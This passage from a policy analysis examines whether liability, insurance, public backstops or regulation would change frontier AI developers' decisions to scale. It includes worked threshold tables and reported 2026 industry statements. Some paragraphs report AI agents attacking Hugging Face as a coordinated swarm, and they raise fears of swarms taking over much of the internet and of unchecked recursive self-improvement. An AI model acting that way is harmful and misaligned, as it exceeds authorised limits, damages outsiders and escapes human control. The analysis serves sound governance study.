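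For nuclear power, the most useful study concerns a different kind of loss, the income an owner loses when a reactor is idle. Around the turn of the century, utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that earned market prices for their electricity, so an idle reactor cost its new owner more directly than it had cost a utility whose prices a regulator set. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those that had not changed hands. She found that safety improved after the sales even though output rose, which is evidence of more care at the same plants. However, her measures covered ordinary safety problems, because there were no meltdowns to count. The result may carry over to AI where a safety failure would interrupt a developer's service, but not where extra safety work only delays a release.

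### Where liability and insurance changed little

The studies of bank owners' liability and workers' compensation discussed earlier also suggest that people respond to potential losses, but research in other fields is less encouraging. In 2020, Michelle Mello and her co-authors reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice and found that most showed no link between liability risk and the quality of care. Research on car accidents is mixed about the effect of no-fault insurance, which limits drivers' liability for the injuries they cause. David Loughran found in 2001 that it had no clear effect on fatal accidents, while Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that it increased traffic deaths.

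Insurance may explain part of the malpractice result. Insurers usually base a doctor's premium largely on specialty and location, so a careless surgeon may pay little more than a careful one nearby. Cyber insurance has the same problem, and *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) treats it as a warning for AI.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry. Insurers rely on questionnaires, which may record that a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but miss the old accounts where it is switched off. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to future losses.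 A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and forced them to raise prices sharply. Insurers may even avoid collecting details of an incident, because victims' lawyers could obtain them.

CSIS agrees that cyber insurers never built a good way to verify their customers' security, although the market had about 20 years to mature. Tech Policy Press is more positive and credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. Neither this claim nor Schwarcz and Wolff's account includes a comparison like the one between Michigan and Illinois, so neither shows how many attacks insurance prevented or encouraged.

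Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that AI needs rules that apply before harm occurs, such as mandatory audits and incident reporting. In a later post, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they discuss California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. But the law caps penalties at $1 million, a trivial sum for the largest companies.

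### When insurers do reduce losses

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout responds to the sceptics by weighing an insurer's efforts to prevent losses against the carelessness its cover encourages. He argues that insurance can reduce harm only if firms would otherwise take too little care, for instance because they are judgment-proof or overconfident, and if the insurer has the means and the motive to correct this. He expects the largest benefit from insuring catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because market pressure is weakest there.

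This account fits the Michigan result well, since many gas stations could not afford a major leak and insurers could easily check a tank's age and construction. It also helps explain why cyber insurance failed. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers competing for customers in a growing market tend to avoid expensive technical assessments. Trout would reduce that pressure by having a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, cover the few major developers.

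Cyber insurance also suffers from poor data and a risk that keeps changing. AI shares both problems, and a single insurer would not solve them. Insurers may also misjudge their customers. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. They also report that only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout himself asks, in a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on the Institute for Law & AI's website, whether insurers will spread good practices or merely help their customers avoid liability.

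Insurers can also improve safety without pricing each customer accurately. Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims, with identifying practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. A profession can learn from such cases even if individual doctors don't respond much to the threat of a lawsuit. AI developers could likewise pool data on incidents and learn from them, whatever the size of their retentions.

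### From gas stations to AI developers

The largest fifth of Texas drillers, those with more than about $1 million in annual revenue, hardly reacted to the bond rule. The leading AI developers are thousands of times larger. For a $50 billion loss, the $200 billion developer in the running example resembles a large driller because it could already pay, so requiring it to prove this would add little deterrence. For a $1 trillion loss, it would be $800 billion short, like a small driller that can't cover its damages, but no bond seller could guarantee that amount. The Texas study therefore offers more support for requiring financial security from AI startups than from the largest companies.

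Another obstacle is that AI disasters may be too rare to show whether a policy works. Michigan had about 25,000 sites and more than 1,600 leaks a year before it changed its policy, so an improvement showed up quickly. If five AI developers each had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, there would be one about every 200 years. Halving the risk would make that one every 400 years, a difference nobody could detect by counting disasters.

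The improvement in both Michigan and Texas came partly because the worst operations closed or were sold. This might not happen in AI, since a government could hesitate to let one of five developers fail. Most of the Texas wells that changed hands went to companies with better records, but a failed AI developer's staff and technology might not go to a developer with a better record.

Neither study found that making firms pay caused a large fall in the industry's activity. In Michigan, insurance added only about $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a station's costs, too little to close most profitable stations but enough to make replacing an old tank worthwhile. But the full $1,220 million fee for the example developer's risks exceeds the $1 billion a year that the proposed new model would earn before accidents, and these studies cannot show how an industry would respond to a charge of that size.

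## Would any of this change a developer's decision to scale?

A developer deciding whether to train a larger model is choosing an activity level. One way to compare the devices is by how dangerous the model would have to be before the developer refused to build it. Suppose the $200 billion developer in the running example could train a model that would earn it an extra $10 billion a year. Even after every precaution the developer thought worthwhile, the model would add some yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss.

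If society also gains $10 billion a year, it should refuse the model once the added chance of disaster exceeds 1%, because 1% of the $1 trillion loss is $10 billion. The developer weighs its profit against only what it would have to pay after the disaster. Without a backstop it would pay $200 billion, so it refuses only when the added chance exceeds 5%, because 5% of $200 billion equals its $10 billion profit.

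| Terms | Developer's cost if the disaster happens | It refuses the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Fee equal to the full expected loss, charged in advance | equivalent to $1,000 billion | 1% |
| No backstop, shareholders liable without limit, 52% collected | $616 billion | 1.6% |
| No backstop | $200 billion | 5% |
| $15 billion retention and 20% coinsurance | $200 billion | 5% |
| $15 billion retention and 10% coinsurance | $113.5 billion | 8.8% |
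| $15 billion retention and recourse that succeeds 30% of the time | $70.5 billion on average | 14% |
| $15 billion retention only | $15 billion | 67% |

At a 3% chance, the model would cause an average of $30 billion of harm a year and earn $10 billion. Only the fee and unlimited shareholder liability would stop the developer from building it. Otherwise, the developer would build it with or without a backstop. The backstop changes the decision only when the chance is above 5%, and a 20% coinsurance share removes that effect.

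These risks are very high. A 5% yearly chance adds up to about 40% over ten years. On these numbers, society should accept the model if the true chance is below 1%, and a measure that stopped it would do harm.

### What moves the answer

The thresholds are proportional to the profit. If the model earned only $1 billion a year, society should refuse it above a 0.1% chance of disaster, and the uncovered developer would refuse it above 0.5%. If it earned $20 billion, those figures would be 2% and 10%, and a developer that owed only its $15 billion retention would build the model even if disaster were certain. Developers may expect profits on this scale. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was describing a $30 trillion market before its share offering. Capturing 0.1% of that market would bring in $30 billion a year in revenue.

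Profit is an imperfect measure of what society gains. If the model helped cure a disease, patients would gain more than they paid. With another $40 billion a year of such benefits, society's threshold would rise to 5%, and the uncovered developer would make the right choice. But a larger model also takes customers from rivals. If $8 billion of the $10 billion profit came at rivals' expense, society would gain only $2 billion, and its threshold would fall to 0.2%.

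The developer also acts on its own estimate of the danger. If it underestimates the chance of catastrophe tenfold, it will refuse the model only when the true chance exceeds 50% without a backstop, or 88% with 10% coinsurance. A fee would depend on the state's estimate instead, which could also be wrong.

A developer might still build the model even if it accepted an alarming estimate of the risk. Pringle reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. That upper limit is about 1% a year, and it covers all AI and a far worse outcome than a trillion-dollar loss. A developer that applied the 1% to the loss in the example would still build the model under every set of terms in the table except the fee, where the decision would be close.

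Investors give less weight to losses that come later. Suppose the profit arrives this year but the disaster would happen five years from now, after thieves had copied the model. Investors who want a 10% yearly return would treat a $200 billion loss then as about $124 billion today, so they would reject the model only if the chance of disaster were above 8%. Investors who want 25%, as backers of a young company might, would reject it only above 15%. An executive who expected to leave before the disaster might ignore the loss altogether.

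### Is insolvency the main problem?

The table assumes that the developer weighs its possible losses sensibly but takes too much risk because it cannot pay for all of them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout concludes that other problems matter more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if the companies they ran, OpenAI and xAI, always had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

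Trout's main explanation is the race for market share. In early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected an enormous market. A startup that spends more than it earns can lose its investors if its growth stalls, so falling behind may look like a more immediate threat than a lawsuit over a rare disaster. Trout adds that the industry's leaders seem to believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will shape humanity's future. If they do believe this, a larger possible fine is unlikely to change their decision to scale.

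Competition encourages companies to fix safety problems that customers notice, such as chatbots inventing facts, because the fixes win business. Companies don't win business by preventing a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey shows what researchers think companies should do, but not that competition is the reason companies fall short.

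Safety research has a related problem, since one company pays the full cost of developing a technique that rivals can copy. Overconfidence makes matters worse. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suggests a "winner's curse", in which the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

The example supports Trout's intuition about the cash. If the developer raised another $20 billion from investors and kept it in reserve, its owners would have $220 billion to lose, and the threshold would fall only from 5% to 4.5%. Raising $80 billion instead would lower it to 3.6%. But Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that private insurers could cover. For a trillion-dollar loss, the developer's threshold is 5% rather than society's 1% entirely because the developer cannot pay the full loss. His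 conclusion therefore applies better to private insurance than to a public backstop, which exists for losses that would bankrupt the developer.

Competition can matter just as much. Suppose that holding back would raise the developer's yearly chance of commercial failure by 10 percentage points. The owners lose the same $200 billion whether a competitor or a court ruins the company, so this added risk would cost them an average of $20 billion a year. The larger model would then be worth $30 billion to them instead of $10 billion, and they would accept a chance of disaster of up to 15%. If they also underestimated the danger by a factor of ten, they would go ahead even if disaster were certain, because they would put the chance at only 10%.

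Extended shareholder liability helps because it makes a catastrophe worse for the owners than commercial failure. If they paid double liability in full, a catastrophe would cost them $400 billion and commercial failure $200 billion, so the threshold would fall from 15% to 7.5%. A fee on every developer could help more because it would also discourage rivals from building the model, so holding back would be less likely to ruin a company.

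Weil makes a stronger case for pricing the risk. Insurers could base premiums on a model's training compute, test results and planned uses, and charge more for systems they found hard to evaluate. A new frontier training run would trigger a new assessment, so the premium would be a direct factor in the decision to scale.

The premiums would probably be too small to stop the model in the example. At the 6% to 10% that insurers quoted to Trout, $20 billion of cover would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year. Even if the new model accounted for the entire premium, the developer would keep at least $8 billion of the extra profit. Weil argues that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford insurance. But a premium that developers can easily afford will not slow them much. Weil also accepts that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because an insurer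 that could not pay for a catastrophe has little more at stake than an auditor.

### What developers said about slowing down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he did not give fear of having to pay for such damage as a reason to slow down.

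Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Amodei said that coordinating the pace would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is consistent with Trout's view that competition is a large part of the problem.

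*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him saying that pacing would be "well worth this cost", though by pacing he did not mean stopping. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had already written that the company would support international efforts to determine when development should slow or stop.

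Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that market incentives and legal liability were the best safeguards because people would not want agents that failed to do what they asked (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). That argument applies better to harm to customers than to harm to outsiders. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

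David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for rules that favoured them. Bessent likewise said the companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

Anthropic did slow down somewhat. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks developers need to stop.

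Such a delay is cheaper than not building a model, so liability might have more influence on the decision to delay. In the example, delaying the larger model by six weeks would cost about $1.2 billion in lost profit. The table shows how much the delay would have to reduce the chance of the trillion-dollar loss to be worthwhile.

| Who decides | Reduction needed to justify a six-week delay |
|---|---|
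| Society | 0.12 percentage points |
| Developer without a backstop | 0.6 points |
| Developer with a $15 billion retention and 10% coinsurance | 1 point |
| Developer with a $15 billion retention only | 7.7 points |

Anthropic's delay shows that a developer can slow down without a law or a damages award. It does not show how much cost a company would bear for the sake of safety. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier in November, in a record-breaking offering, so it had new investors to satisfy. Its share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for waiting.

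### When nobody is left to collect

Devices that take effect after a disaster work only if someone survives it. If an event killed everyone, there would be no claimants, no courts and no state to pay compensation. A larger retention, a higher coinsurance share or unlimited shareholder liability would therefore give the developer no further reason to guard against such an event. The owners and managers have a personal reason to prevent it, since they would die too, but each stands to lose only their own life and may think the risk is small.

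The state would therefore have to charge developers beforehand or limit scaling directly. Trout's proposed fee could work as a tax on extinction risk, and so could Weil's punitive damages for near-misses if smaller accidents came first.

A fee for extinction risk would amount to a ban even if the estimated risk were small. US agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, without counting anyone abroad or in later generations. A yearly extinction risk of one in 100,000 would then justify a fee of $34 billion, more than three times the model's extra profit. At Hubinger's upper figure of about 1% a year, the fee would roughly equal US annual output. The developer would build the model only if the state put the risk below one in 340,000, and nobody can estimate the risk that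 precisely.

Safety work on smaller catastrophes may also reduce the risk of extinction. Trout expects the two kinds of risk to share causes, and Weil argues that better containment and closer monitoring would help with both. If they are right, a retention could indirectly make extinction less likely. But this argument only covers how carefully a developer works, and a developer that improved its containment could then decide that it was safe to train a much larger model.

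Direct limits don't require putting a price on extinction, though someone still has to decide how strict they should be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that legislation include both speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, and wider measures to pace the frontier. A waiting period like the one Anthropic adopted would restrict a part of scaling that a fee on training compute could miss. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so a developer could make rapid progress without much larger training runs.

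### Three views of a public backstop

Supporters of a designed backstop compare it with the rescue that developers may already expect. Suppose the owners see a 50% chance that the government would save the company and their shares after a trillion-dollar disaster. Their expected loss from such a disaster is then $100 billion, and they would refuse the larger model only if they put the chance of disaster above 10%. A written programme with a $15 billion retention and 10% coinsurance would lower that threshold to 8.8%. It would be stricter than the expected rescue if the owners thought a rescue was more than 43% likely, while a retention alone would be stricter only above 92.5%. A written programme could also come with a fee and safety conditions.

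Opponents of any backstop doubt that a government would keep to strict terms. India removed its suppliers' liability when it wanted more reactors, and Congress would not withdraw cover from nuclear contractors it needed. If a future Congress dropped the coinsurance share to help a struggling developer, the threshold could rise to 67%. Bessent has refused to take responsibility for the companies' losses, which at least leaves their owners in some doubt about a rescue.

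A backstop could also make scaling more profitable, even with well-designed terms. Hospitals and banks might buy more AI services if they knew someone would pay for a disaster. If that raised the larger model's extra profit from $10 billion to $15 billion, a developer with 20% coinsurance would refuse to scale only if the yearly chance of disaster were above 7.5%, instead of 5%. But without a backstop, existing liability law would still allow a model with a 3% yearly chance of disaster, and would leave its victims with $800 billion of unpaid losses.

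People who put regulation first think that both sides expect too much from financial incentives. A rule can forbid the model with the 3% risk whatever the developer can afford, and it can bind every domestic competitor at once. It also works when executives underestimate the danger, as long as the regulator doesn't. Amodei wrote in November that regulation should not weaken existing liability, but he rejected the claim that liability alone could ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under the regulation-first view, a retention is still useful for encouraging the many precautions that no regulator thinks to require, but the decision to train a more dangerous model should not depend on it.

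### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on how dangerous the next model is. In the example, a badly designed backstop changes the decision only when the yearly chance of disaster is above 5%. Someone who thinks the chance is between 1% and 5% has good reason to care more about regulation than about the size of the developer's retention.

The chance of a rescue is also uncertain, but borrowing costs may offer some evidence of it. Lenders charge a company less interest when they expect the government to rescue it, so unusually low rates for a risky AI developer would support the case for replacing an implicit backstop with a written one. The evidence would be imperfect, because a government could protect the lenders and still let the shareholders lose everything.

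Nobody has shown how executives at the largest developers respond to possible losses. Trout's cash example is only a thought experiment, and the best studies of liability and insurance involve gas stations and small oil drillers. If insurers began charging developers a large premium for each frontier training run, researchers could see whether the companies delayed or cancelled any runs.

People who want a slowdown also disagree about how long it must last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but he warns that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China. A large fee on American developers would face the same limit. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require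 an international agreement. If he is right, even a fee that persuaded every American developer to stop would not by itself make the risk very small.
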